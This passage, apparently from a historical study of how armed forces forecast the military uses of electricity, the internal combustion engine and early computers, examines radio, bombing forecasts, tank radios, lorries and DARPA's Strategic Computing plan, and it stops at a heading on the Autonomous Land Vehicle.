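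The strongest evidence that communications mattered most comes from signals intelligence, the interception and reading of an opponent's messages. Ding and Dafoe rely on three episodes from the First World War.

At Tannenberg in August 1914 the Germans destroyed a Russian army and captured about 100,000 men. George Back, a former chief signal officer in the US Army, and the historian George Thompson blamed the defeat largely on "an almost total lack of signal communication". One of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skill to encrypt their wireless messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders. This was a separate failing from the shortage of equipment, since an army with no wireless would have been slow and badly coordinated but couldn't have broadcast its plans to the enemy.

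The second episode is the war against German submarines, which British radio intelligence tracked at sea. Ding and Dafoe cite Arthur Hezlet's judgement, from his history of electronics at sea, that this intelligence was the most important single factor in the submarines' defeat. Historians more often credit the convoy system that Britain adopted in 1917. The two explanations are compatible, because the Admiralty could steer a convoy away from a submarine only if it knew roughly where the submarine was.

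The third is the Zimmermann telegram, in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States in January 1917. British codebreakers read the message, and its publication angered Americans shortly before their country entered the war. Ding and Dafoe's working paper states that the telegram caused the American entry, which is too strong because Germany had also resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in February, and its submarines were sinking American ships.

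None of the forecasters quoted so far predicted anything like this. Scriven came closest, but only in general terms. Codebreaking was old, but it had depended on capturing messages, and wireless let anyone with a receiver pick them up. Forecasters had considered how electrical communication would help the army using it, but overlooked how it would help the enemy.

### The US Navy's fifteen years

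The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899, but Ding and Dafoe calculate that it took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Following the historian Susan Douglas, they blame senior officers who saw radio as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The official account, Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), supports this explanation for the later years but gives a different one for the first few.

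The first delay was commercial. The Marconi company offered terms that would have given it a monopoly, so the Navy refused and spent two years in "watchful waiting", hoping that better equipment would appear. The British and Italian navies, by contrast, were among Marconi's first customers, according to *Beyond the Ionosphere*, a NASA history. In 1903 a board of five American officers compared rival sets, and *History Radio Division* records that the Navy then ordered 20 of the German Slaby-Arco type. By mid-1907 every Navy surface vessel had radio.

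Most of the delay came after the Navy had the equipment. According to Howeth, captains often ordered their wireless rooms to shut down and ignore calls from shore. Captains out of sight of land had always used their own judgement, and radio let a bureau in Washington give them orders. Officers did use it to report their positions and arrange supplies, and operators used it to send messages to their sweethearts. George Clark, the Navy's first civilian radio expert, remembered that older officers distrusted wireless and joked about it.

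The officers also had better reasons for doubt. In January 1906 Rear Admiral Robley Evans spread five ships in a scouting line on the way to the Caribbean and tried to keep them in touch by radio. Static blocked reception for 12 to 14 hours at a time, and the *Maryland* sent one message to the *Colorado* twelve times without an acknowledgement. Evans concluded that a fleet could not rely on radio between its scouts. Howeth thinks poor training and badly adjusted sets were largely to blame, and notes that the *Maryland*, which got the best results, had an ordinary transmitter.

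The next year the Navy tried radiotelephones, which carried speech. According to Howeth, it ordered 26 sets for ships about to sail round the world and gave the manufacturer 40 days to build them. Nobody trained the watch officers to use them. The crew of the *Ohio* eventually got theirs working and broadcast phonograph records. The Navy put the equipment into storage afterwards and did not have radiotelephones again until 1917. The failure convinced many officers that they could never depend on radio to talk between ships.

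Many officers also believed that gunfire would destroy the large antennas in battle. By 1910 the Navy had tested a full-length antenna rigged low along the ship's side, out of the way of gunfire, and it worked at 15 to 20 miles. But no single office had the authority to impose such a system on the fleet. When a young officer, Stanley Hooper, asked for a postgraduate course in radio, the Bureau of Navigation replied that "this branch will not require the services of officers". In 1911 Captain W. F. Fullam complained that the Navy's tactics and signals had not improved "one iota" in more than twenty years. The gunnery rules for 1912 finally required ships to repeat every visual signal by radio during target practice.

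The people who wrote this history had reason to make the sceptics look foolish. Howeth was a retired naval captain who wrote under the auspices of the Bureau of Ships and dedicated his book to Hooper, and Clark was a radio man too. Howeth does also record the equipment's faults in detail. Fiske's reported dismissal of radio in 1904 needs similar care, since Ding and Dafoe took it from Douglas, who took it from Howeth. It does fit the doubts of the time, and Howeth supports his account of those doubts with an article Fiske wrote in 1903.

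A shortage of skilled people also slowed electrification. Fiske complained in 1896 that most of the men who had become proficient in electricity had left for civilian jobs. Ding and Dafoe report that the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month in the years before the war, while civilian employers offered about $100 for similar skills.

The main error here was the Navy's resistance to radio, a support use, and nothing suggests that enthusiasm for electrical weapons caused it. Howeth comes closest to supporting the weapons-bias claim when he remarks that if officers had taken as little interest in gunnery as in radio, the country would have had a fleet in name only. But officers cared about seamanship and engineering as well as gunnery.

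The Royal Navy's experience shows that such resistance was avoidable. British ships exchanged messages at 74 miles in the manoeuvres of 1899, a year after the experimenter Henry Jackson had reached 14 miles. Admiral Jackie Fisher, who ran the service from 1904, wanted the central control that American captains feared. He made radio a key part of his plan to protect trade with centrally controlled forces, and he gave his battlecruisers high masts to improve reception.

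### Russian mines and missing telephones

Russia seems at first to have chosen electric weapons over support. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from its Mine School. But in 1914 its army had very few telephones and poor codes.

Ding and Dafoe attribute this to the state of Russian industry. A small group of specialists could run a mine school, but equipping an army with telephones and radios took factories and thousands of trained people. Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers, whom the war cut off. Before the war, the army had tried hard to change this by training scientists, subsidising domestic firms and testing new equipment. An army can therefore end up with good electrical weapons and poor communications without intending to.

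Russia managed submarines much better than signals. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first submarine minelayer in 1912. Its *Bars*-class boats sank eight ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, while the British submarines there sank 15 in total. If general backwardness had held Russia back, its submarines should have suffered as much as its signals did.

The comparison is imperfect because submarines of the period ran on electric motors and storage batteries when submerged, so they were partly a use of electricity themselves, and because Russia had depended on Germany for engines. If the submarine counts even partly as an electrical weapon, the weapons-bias claim is also weaker, since one of electricity's largest effects on the war at sea came through a weapon, and Fiske had predicted in 1886 that electricity would be very useful in submarine boats.

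### The death ray and radar

The idea of an electric ray persisted into the 1930s. In January 1935 Harry Wimperis, the director of scientific research at the British Air Ministry, asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. In a working paper, Ding and Dafoe attribute the question to rumours that Germany had a death ray. Their source is a 2004 article in a physics newsletter, but the main events are well established.

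Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that dangerously heating a pilot's body from a distance would take far more power than any existing transmitter could produce. Watson-Watt reported this and offered to work on "the difficult, but less unpromising, problem of radio-detection". On 26 February he and Wilkins used a BBC transmitter near Daventry to detect a bomber in flight, and the Air Ministry soon paid for more research.

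The enquiry started the British radar programme, but radar would have been developed without it. American naval engineers noticed in 1930 that aircraft reflected radio waves, and German researchers were working on detection by 1934. The Air Ministry asked about a weapon first, which fits the claim that weapons attract attention, but within a few weeks it dropped the idea and pursued detection. During the Second World War the main American office for military research spent $128 million of its $457 million on radar and radar countermeasures, more than on any other category.

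Radar is a mixed case. It warned of approaching bombers and also aimed guns, so a forecaster who expected radio waves to help destroy aircraft was indirectly right.

### The four questions for electricity

The forecasters who expected rays and shocks were inventors, trade journalists and magazine writers working between 1889 and 1911. Officers writing at the same time expected mines, lamps, electric gun firing and telegraphs. Fiske made his predictions in 1886, when most of the devices already existed in some form, so he had an easier task than someone trying to predict the technology of 1950.

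Armed forces bought roughly what their officers described, and there is no sign that any bought a ray weapon. In both Russia and the United States, the earliest purchases tended to be for mines and gunnery, because a battery was enough to fire a fuse. Lighting, telephones and wireless followed as dynamos and radio equipment improved.

Communications, and the intelligence taken from them, had probably been the most important military use of electricity by 1918. An admiral without wireless could not reach a ship beyond the horizon, but gunners without central fire control could still aim their own guns at shorter ranges. This ranking is a judgement, and the submarine makes it less certain.

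For the press and the inventors, the first part of the weapons-bias claim holds whether mixed uses count as weapons or as support, because the rays they predicted were imaginary. The second part holds less clearly, since even the popular forecasts sometimes mentioned signalling. For officers, the evidence goes against the claim under either classification. They expected electricity to improve gunnery, and it did. Their serious errors were failing to anticipate interception and, in the US Navy, making hardly any use of radio to direct the fleet's movements for years after installing it.

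## What did armed forces expect from the internal combustion engine?

Armed forces used the internal combustion engine in lorries, tanks and aeroplanes. Before 1914 they wanted it mainly for hauling supplies and scouting, while novelists and aviators were already describing armoured fighting machines and battles in the air. Between the wars, serving officers made the boldest forecasts, most of which were about weapons. British officials also made numerical estimates of what bombers would do, which makes their forecasts unusually easy to check.

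### Lorries on subsidy

An army needs thousands of lorries in wartime and very few in peacetime, so several European governments paid subsidies to civilian owners, who ran the lorries for their own business and agreed to hand them over in an emergency.

The British War Office was slow to adopt lorries because it at first preferred tractors, which haul their loads behind them. In 1908 Commercial Motor's *War Offices and Mechanical Transport* judged it too early to call the War Office a laggard but found Germany "wide awake". The War Office switched to lorries in September 1911. According to Commercial Motor's *Some Military Motor Vehicle History*, the War Office offered owners £8 to £12 for enrolling a lorry, depending on the type of drive, and £15 a year afterwards. It also set up a committee to reduce the variety of spare parts. By March 1912 the army had 15 mechanical transport companies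 and planned four more.

Inspectors toured the country and earmarked several hundred civilian lorries. Commercial Motor's *In the Service of the Government* reported that the British Army's September 1912 manoeuvres were its first to include motor transport on a large scale. One division used only steam wagons, so the army had not yet settled on the petrol engine.

Owners disliked the terms, which Commercial Motor's *War Office and Petrol Lorries* called "inadequate and uncommercial". In May 1912, after the hauliers Pickfords and other large buyers had refused to take part, the MP William Joynson-Hicks asked why the War Office had not consulted the firms that used lorries. The junior war minister, Colonel Seely, replied that it had seemed best to consult the makers and that he proposed no changes to the specifications (Hansard, 1912). The trade press was still complaining in 1913. These arguments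 were about price and design, and both sides assumed that the army would need lorries.

By 1914 the army had a more ambitious plan to replace the cavalry's first-line transport with columns of fast motor vehicles, which would carry food and ammunition from the railhead directly to the cavalry, the most advanced troops. Commercial Motor's *Chariots of Modern Warfare* noted that no army had attempted this before. The army meant to test the plan in that summer's manoeuvres but cancelled the manoeuvres as war approached. The plan was meant to solve the problem of moving supplies forward from the railhead, which had defeated the Prussian supply columns in 1866 and 1870.

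### Aeroplanes as scouts

In 1908 a British general told a government committee that observing from the air was futile. Three years later, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on strategy, designed the Royal Flying Corps in only a few months. France then had about 263 military airmen, while the British Army had about eleven and the Royal Navy eight.

The planners thought that a British expeditionary force might have to operate on its own, and that information would matter more to it than to a larger continental army. So they made reconnaissance the first duty of the corps's army wing, which was to have seven squadrons of twelve aeroplanes. David Henderson, one of the three officers who drafted the scheme, had written a book on reconnaissance. Another, Frederick Sykes, had watched French aeroplanes in 1910 and concluded that cavalry could no longer compete with them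 at long range.

The army's aeroplane competition of August 1912 tested for the qualities a scout needed. According to the RAF Museum's *Larkhill*, the requirements included carrying 350 pounds for four and a half hours, reaching 55 miles an hour and taking off from long grass or harrowed ground within 100 yards.

Some airmen had already used aeroplanes as weapons. On 1 November 1911 an Italian lieutenant, Giulio Gavotti, dropped four small bombs by hand in Libya during Italy's war with Turkey. He saw smoke from the first but could not tell whether the others had any effect. The Royal Navy's airmen were less committed to scouting than the army's, and spent the years before the First World War experimenting without a settled plan for using aircraft at sea.

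### Land ironclads and battles in the air

Civilians expected the new machines to do much more of the fighting. H. G. Wells's short story *The Land Ironclads*, which the *Strand Magazine* published in 1903, describes huge armoured machines that cross trenches and shoot the soldiers defending them. Grahame-White and Harper (1912), an aviator and a journalist, predicted that the next great war would begin "several thousand feet in the air", as each side tried to cripple the other's aeroplanes. They also expected aeroplanes to rush reinforcements to the front, a support use that armies did not develop on any scale until decades later.

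Judged by these forecasts, armed forces before 1914 underrated the engine's use in weapons. An Austrian officer, Günther Burstyn, designed a tracked armoured gun vehicle in 1911, and an Australian engineer, Lancelot de Mole, sent the War Office a tank design in 1912, but neither design led to an order. The British Army first used tanks in September 1916, thirteen years after Wells's story. Fighter aircraft also appeared only after the war began.

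The officers were nevertheless right about the coming war, which began on the ground. Only four of the British army wing's seven squadrons were ready in August 1914, but within weeks their crews had reported the German First Army turning east of Paris, which helped the Allies to counter-attack on the Marne. Once the front stopped moving, the army urgently needed aeroplanes with wireless, and it could equip them quickly because its airship crews had experimented with the equipment before the war. Sykes's *Aviation in Peace and War* lists six kinds of wartime work that aircraft did with the army: reconnaissance, photography, wireless, bombing, contact patrol and fighting. Four of these involved gathering or passing on information, including contact patrol, which meant keeping track of one's own infantry.

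Wells set no date for his predictions, but a war ministry in 1912 had to buy machines that would work within a year or two. The engines of the time could lift only a small load of bombs.

### What air leaders expected from bombers

Giulio Douhet, the Italian officer who became the best-known advocate of air power, was unusual before 1914 in wanting bombers. Early in 1914 he ordered a three-engined bomber without going through the budget, and the army transferred him to an infantry division. That December, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he proposed a force of 500 bombers that would drop 125 tons a day on the enemy's most vital and least protected points.

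He set out the full argument in *The Command of the Air*, first published in 1921, starting with ground warfare. If a soldier in a trench has a musket that fires once a minute, and attackers need a minute to reach him, two attackers are enough, because he can hit only one. If he has a rifle that fires 30 rounds a minute, it takes 31. He concluded that better firearms helped the defender, which was why the First World War had dragged on. It was also why civilians had been fairly safe, since an enemy had to break through the front to reach them.

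Aeroplanes could fly over the front. Douhet claimed that nothing on the ground could interfere with an aeroplane in flight. He therefore expected the advantage to return to the attacker, and thought no army in the Alps or fleet at sea could protect Italian cities. He argued that a quarter of the World War's destruction would have ended the war if it had happened in eight days. He concluded that a country with command of the air would need its army only to mop up afterwards.

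The musket calculation is sound, but the argument also depends on bombers reaching their targets and hitting them, and Douhet gave little evidence that they would do either. The eight-day estimate was a guess.

British air leaders had similar expectations, also based on thin evidence. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force through the 1920s, believed that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to buildings. The historian Heather Venable, in *#BookReview*, describes the ratio as "seemingly wrought out of thin air". The air force's priorities matched its theory. When the British Army asked in 1922 for eight squadrons for reconnaissance and liaison with ground troops, the air force supplied three.

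### Fifty casualties a ton

In 1924 the Air Staff estimated that each ton of bombs on a city would kill or injure fifty people. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of British wartime social policy, traces this figure to the small German raids of 1917–18. Planners then multiplied the figure by ever larger estimates of the tonnage Germany could drop. By 1937 most senior civil officials no longer knew where the figure had come from. Reports of a few raids on Barcelona, where 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties, led the Air Raid Precautions Department to raise it to 72 casualties per ton.

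Titmuss compares the forecasts with the results in *Arithmetic of Stress*:

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton of bombs on large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in 1940–41 |
| British civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in the first year | 222,000 in the whole war |

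The 1937 forecast of 600,000 killed and 1.2 million injured assumed fifty casualties per ton of bombs, which implies about 36,000 tons. Germany dropped about 57,000 tons on the United Kingdom by the end of 1941, but over far more than the forecast's 60 days, and each ton caused far fewer casualties.

Officials also expected panic. In 1937–38 the London police commissioner asked for about 17,000 troops to help control crowds fleeing the capital. A committee of psychiatrists suggested in 1938 that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent out a million burial forms.

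The planners overlooked homelessness. Bombs drove about 35 people from their homes for every civilian killed, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, temporarily or permanently. Titmuss finds that a ton of bombs killed fewer people but damaged more housing than the planners had assumed. The authorities had studied the cost of rebuilding but had given little thought to where people would sleep after losing their homes.

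Civil defence planners have a duty to prepare for the worst, so some of the overestimate was prudence. Shelters and evacuation also saved lives, and Germany did not bomb Britain when war broke out. Titmuss still thinks the gap between predicted and actual casualties was too wide to explain on technical grounds alone. He attributes part of it to uncritical use of the 1917–18 figures and exaggerated ideas about air bombardment.

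### The Butt Report

Early in the war the Royal Air Force learned that German defences would shoot down too many of its bombers in daylight, so it sent them at night. Crews then had little more than their eyes to navigate by. They gave encouraging accounts of their raids, which their commanders did not check systematically until the summer of 1941.

That summer D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, examined about 650 photographs that bombers had taken as they released their bombs in June and July. He found that one in three aircraft whose crews said they had attacked the target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over French ports, one in four over Germany, and one in ten over the Ruhr, the main industrial region. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. A five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so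 a crew could count as successful in Butt's figures and still have missed the town. His figures also left out aircraft whose crews had never claimed to reach the target. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* describes the report as "a rude shock".

Douhet had assumed that bombers would have no trouble finding cities. But ground defences forced Bomber Command to fly at night, when its crews often could not find their targets. After the war, researchers estimated that 49 per cent of the bombs it dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

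Navigation was the complementary innovation the bomber needed, and the air force had neglected it. Gee, a radio navigation aid that crews began using in 1942, helped, but according to the Canadian official history, even a good fix placed a crew only somewhere within a diamond three to four miles long. In April 1942, one pilot reported that his "bombs dropped over Germany".

Bombing became far more destructive later, with much larger fleets, better navigation aids and long-range fighter escorts. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* concluded in 1945 that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe. That conclusion does not vindicate Douhet, because it covers fighters and attacks on railways and oil as well as the bombing of cities. But it suggests that air leaders misjudged the timing and method of air power more than its importance.

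### Fuller's tanks

J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer with the British Tank Corps, wrote the most influential early forecast of tank warfare in May 1918. His *Plan 1919* proposed that fast tanks drive through the German front and attack the headquarters behind it, a "pistol shot to the brain" that would leave the army unable to fight. The plan relied on the Medium D, a tank still in development that could in theory reach 20 miles an hour but might not have been ready by 1919.

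Fuller paid attention to communications, since the enemy's command system was his main target, but much less to what his own tanks would need, such as infantry, artillery and repair units that could keep up. The military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued for a force with a larger share of mechanised infantry. Most armies were more cautious than either man. British regulations of 1924 made supporting infantry the main job of tanks, though they allowed for attacks on the enemy's flanks and rear. The French treated tanks as a kind of armoured infantry. In 1928 the War Office disbanded an experimental mechanised force after two seasons of exercises, partly to save money.

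In 1940 German tanks did roughly what Fuller had predicted, driving deep behind the front and disrupting the enemy's command. But they fought in panzer divisions, which combined tanks with infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns. The German general Heinz Guderian, who had studied British experiments, had pressed for this mixture since the late 1920s and rejected the idea of tanks fighting alone. Most senior German officers thought of mechanised forces as a useful but specialised tool until they saw France fall.

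### Tank radios in 1940

Tanks moved too fast for runners, and crews could barely see out. Without radio, they had to follow their original plan or watch for flags and hand signals. *Radio to Free Europe* (Clark, 1998) describes how the Germans gave each platoon commander a two-way radio and the other tanks in the platoon receivers. A commander could then redirect his platoon during a battle. Guderian had worked with wireless sets in 1914 and insisted on a radio in every armoured vehicle.

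Many French tanks had no radio. *The French S35 Was a Good Tank Wasted by Bad Generals*, in the newsletter Trench Art, reports that four in five S35s, one of the best French tanks, lacked one, and that the commander also had to aim and fire the gun. French regulations of 1936 allowed radio only when no other means was available, because the enemy might listen. That fear was sensible after the interceptions of 1914, but the restriction slowed the French.

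The British had been ahead in tank radio in the early 1930s. Before then, crews tuned their radios by hand, and the tank's movement could knock the radios off frequency. Officers of the Royal Tank Corps encouraged the development of crystal-controlled sets with preset frequencies, but these were too expensive and complicated to fit quickly to every tank. Clark finds that the army still landed in France in 1939 with a signals system designed for infantry. He blames the army's rejection of armoured doctrine, the public's fear of bombing and the rapid expansion of the air force. If he is right, exaggerated forecasts about bombing helped to deprive British tanks of the communications they needed.

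Radio made up for some of the weakness of German tanks. Most of those in service before 1940 were light models armed with machine guns or a 20 mm cannon, while the French B-1 bis had 60 mm of armour and a 75 mm gun. But the Germans had other advantages. In September 1939 they had 24 of their 33 tank battalions in six panzer divisions, while the French spread many of theirs among the infantry. In May 1940 the Germans attacked through Luxembourg towards Sedan while the best Allied mobile forces were hurrying into Belgium. Radios in every French tank would not have put those forces in the right place, though they might have helped the Allies recover.

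### Horses and lorries

The German army that overran France travelled mostly on foot and by horse. Panzerworld's *Horses in the German Army* gives its strength on 1 March 1939 as 3.7 million men, 590,250 horses and 124,308 lorries, or about one lorry for every thirty men. For individual divisions, the military history site Lone Sentry gives these approximate figures:

| German infantry division | Horses | Motor vehicles, excluding motorcycles |
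|---|---|---|
| Old type | 5,300 | 950 |
| On the Eastern Front from 1943 | 6,300 | 400 |
| 1944 type | 4,600 | 600 |

The British and American armies had replaced almost all their horses with motor vehicles by the time they entered the war, although the Americans kept some mules for mountains. American factories built more than two million military lorries during the war, and the United States sent the Soviet Union more than 400,000 lorries and jeeps. From 1943 these vehicles made the Red Army more mobile while the German army was becoming less so.

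Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 with up to 750,000 horses and mules, according to John Perry, though other estimates start at 600,000. Its lorries had to carry supplies from the railheads to the armoured divisions while German engineers converted the broader Soviet track to the German gauge. A lorry that covered 200 kilometres a day on bad roads could deliver daily to troops 100 kilometres from the railhead, but only every four days to troops 400 kilometres away. It also delivered less on each longer trip because it had to carry fuel for the whole journey there and back, according to WW2 Clash's *The Logistics That Support the Blitzkrieg*. Sherman's horse teams had faced a similar limit in the 1860s.

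The lorries wore out quickly. The army had requisitioned many of them from across occupied Europe, so mechanics needed parts for many different models, the problem that the War Office's committee had tried to prevent in 1911. Infantry and horse-drawn guns fell behind the tanks, which had to stop and wait for infantry and supplies. Army Group Centre halted around Smolensk in late July and did not resume its main advance on Moscow until the beginning of October. The reasons included a shortage of transport, Soviet counter-attacks and Hitler's decision to send tanks south towards Kiev, and historians still disagree about their relative weight.

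By 1943 the army had responded to the shortage by replacing more than half the motor vehicles in its eastern infantry divisions with extra horses. These divisions could then march no faster than a nineteenth-century army. Davie's study of how horse-drawn armies worked covers 1618 to 1945.

It is hard to say how far this was a misjudgement. Hitler gave the air force first claim on production, and lorries competed with tanks for what remained. But Germany also lacked the car industry and the oil to motorise an army of millions, much as Russia had lacked the factories to equip its army with telephones in 1914. Different priorities would therefore have eased the shortage but not ended it.

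### Two periods, two answers

Before 1914, the people who predicted that the engine would be used in weapons were mainly civilians, such as Wells, Grahame-White and Harper. Officers expected lorries to carry supplies and aeroplanes to scout, and they spent money on lorry subsidies and reconnaissance squadrons. During the war, aircraft were most valuable for scouting and directing artillery, because cavalry could not pass the trenches and generals had no other way to see far behind them. Artillery spotting is a mixed use, but counting it as a weapons use would only suggest that officers had expected too little from weapons. None of the three parts of the weapons-bias claim holds for these officers, who erred in the opposite direction by failing to foresee the tank and the fighter.

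Between the wars, air force officers such as Douhet and Trenchard made the most extreme forecasts, and the British government based its civil defence plans on the Air Staff's numbers. The British air force put its money into bombers and gave the army less help with reconnaissance than the army wanted. Germany prioritised aircraft and tanks over lorries. Aircraft and tanks mattered enormously in the Second World War, but so did lorries, because horses could not keep up with tanks and an army without enough lorries had to slow its tanks down.

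The first part of the claim clearly holds for bombers in this period, and so does the third, because air forces made the error themselves. The second part holds for bomber navigation and for French and British tank radios. These uses are mixed, but if they were classed as weapons uses, the omission would still be an error, a failure to understand the weapon. The German lorry shortage is weaker evidence because industry explains so much of it. The British Army weakens the case further, since it began motorising its supply units in the 1920s on a very small budget.

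The verdict for the interwar years also depends on whether aircraft count as a use of the internal combustion engine, since most lists of general-purpose technologies leave them out. If they count, the interwar bomber is the best support so far for the weapons-bias claim. Without aircraft, the evidence is limited to tanks, tank radios and lorries, and most armies in fact expected too little of the tank.

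## What did armed forces expect from computers and early AI?

Armed forces paid for many of the first electronic computers. They published few forecasts of what the machines would do, so the best evidence of their expectations is what they ordered. Public promises about early AI were far more common. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, asked Congress to pay for intelligent machines and listed what those machines would be able to do.

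### Four early projects

The US Army wanted the ENIAC to calculate artillery firing tables, which give gun crews the barrel angle for each range and correct for wind, temperature and other conditions. One table required about 3,000 trajectories. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours for each, or about 30 working years for the whole table. In 1943 the Army agreed to pay engineers at the University of Pennsylvania for an electronic machine that could calculate a trajectory in 30 seconds. They finished it in late 1945, after the war had ended, and its first large job was a set of calculations for the hydrogen bomb.

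British codebreakers at Bletchley Park used Colossus against the Lorenz cipher, which protected teleprinter messages between Hitler's headquarters and his senior generals. Colossus read an intercepted message from punched tape at 5,000 characters a second and counted patterns for each possible starting position of some of the cipher machine's wheels. The correct position produced a slightly uneven count. Some managers at Bletchley doubted that so many valves would run reliably, but Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, built the first Colossus at his own laboratory anyway. It began work in early 1944, and Bletchley had ten by the end of the war. Forecasts about electricity before 1914 had overlooked interception, which thirty years later was the reason for building one of the first electronic computers. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so the machine influenced hardly any forecasts.

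The US Air Force started Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs) in 1947 to plan supply, training and deployment. Its chief mathematician, George Dantzig, wrote the planner's problem as a set of equations. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the amounts of each activity, such as training a crew or flying a cargo trip. Each activity j has a cost cⱼ and uses or produces a quantity aᵢⱼ of each item i, such as fuel or pilots. The planner has to choose amounts, none below zero, that make the total cost c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … as small as possible while satisfying, for every item i, the condition

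aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … = bᵢ

where bᵢ is the quantity available or required. An airlift planner, for example, must decide whether an experienced crew should fly cargo now or teach new crews who can fly later.

Dantzig called this linear programming, because "programme" was the military word for such a plan. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and if a best plan exists, at least one corner is a best plan. His simplex method starts at one corner, moves to a better neighbouring corner, and repeats until no neighbour is better. In an early trial, clerks with desk calculators took about 120 working days to solve a problem with nine equations and 77 unknowns. Air Force plans had far more of both, so the Air Force helped to pay for a computer at the National Bureau of Standards and installed a UNIVAC, one of the first commercial machines, in the Pentagon in 1952. Even these could not optimise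 a full plan, so SCOOP's staff often used a simplified version that worked out what a given plan would require, without searching for a better one.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force developed SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) to defend against bombers. It took over Whirlwind, a computer that MIT engineers had begun as a flight simulator for the Navy. Radars sent the positions of aircraft to SAGE's computers by telephone line, and the computers combined them into one picture. Operators picked out a suspicious aircraft with a light gun, and the computer worked out a course for an interceptor. The first centre opened in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, which SAGE could not stop. Estimates of its cost start at about $8 billion.

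| Project | Buyer | Intended job | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | US Army | Firing tables | Mixed |
| Colossus | British codebreakers | Reading enemy messages | Support |
| Project SCOOP | US Air Force | Planning supply and training | Support |
| SAGE | US Air Force | Tracking bombers and directing interceptors | Mixed |

### What the forecasters of 1945 missed

The best-known official forecast of the period is *Toward New Horizons*, which a group of scientists under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán delivered to the US Army Air Forces in December 1945. General Henry Arnold, their commander, had asked for a guide to research over the following decades. In an interim report that August, the group had said it expected aircraft to fly much faster than sound, unmanned weapons to cross several thousand miles, and missiles that found their own targets to shoot down bombers. It also expected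 nearly perfect communication between commanders and pilots, navigation in any weather, and air supply for troops far from home.

This list includes support uses, and much of it came true. But none of the group's main predictions was about computing, a general technology that many of its predictions would depend on, both for weapons such as guided missiles and for support uses such as all-weather navigation. The omission is understandable, because few people outside the project had heard of the ENIAC before the Army showed it to the press in February 1946.

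### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

The Strategic Computing Initiative is the closest precedent for today's military AI programmes, because a defence agency was trying to speed up the development of a general technology and justify the work by the technology's uses. The main history is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned the book and later withdrew its support. Roland and Shiman interviewed many of the people involved but never got full access to the agency's files.

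Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped design the internet's basic protocols, proposed the programme in 1982. Japan had just announced its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and Kahn thought American universities had more good ideas than money. He wanted to fund what he called the technology base: better chips, then computers with many processors, then AI software to run on them. He was sure military uses would follow but thought nobody could honestly predict which ones or when. He liked to compare demanding such predictions to asking Lewis and Clark, who explored the American West in 1804–06, to describe beforehand what they would find.

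DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, agreed with Kahn about the research but not about how to present it. Cooper had tried the idea out on members of Congress and their aides, who told him that a request for $600 million or $700 million needed a clear, hard-hitting proposal. He asked Kahn for military applications with dates. Kahn's draft of May 1983 included a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an unmanned underwater vehicle. It gave these applications less than a fifth of the proposed budget, $130.5 million of $689 million.

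That September Kahn went into hospital for an operation, and Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist new to DARPA, rewrite the plan. Kahn called the result "inflammatory". Under pressure he supplied the timetables Cooper wanted, on condition that nobody's name appeared on the document. In Kahn's drafts, progress in chips would make new computers possible, which would make new applications possible. The final version, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), instead used the needs of the applications to determine what researchers should work on in software, computers and chips.

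The plan offered one application to each service:

- The Army would get the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an unmanned scout that could plan a route, drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back.
- The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate, a computer that would advise a fighter pilot on everything from a failing hydraulic system to tactics.
- The Navy would get Battle Management, software that would estimate what the enemy was doing, propose ways to strike and draft the operations plan.

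Cooper's reason was mainly political. As Roland and Shiman put it, admirals and generals were unlikely to endorse new chips, but they might support a machine that helped a pilot hit his target. He also believed that a fixed goal gave researchers direction and gave Congress something to measure. Kahn and his colleagues objected that this method had worked for NASA's Moon programme because its engineers already understood most of the technology. They argued that a research programme aimed at one specified machine would spend its money on staying on schedule and might pass over better discoveries. Roland and Shiman fault both men for leaving out how laboratory results would reach the applications. An engineer designing the Pilot's Associate in 1985 could either count on a computer that did not yet exist or settle for an ordinary one, in which case the application would do nothing to advance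 the technology.

None of the three applications was strictly a weapon. The scout and the planning software were support uses, and the Pilot's Associate was a mixed use because it would have helped a pilot navigate as well as fight. But the plan also looked ahead to "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*. Critics in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility warned that the scout would soon become a robot tank. Roland and Shiman remark that uniformed officers saw the same war machines in the plan and liked them.

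### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

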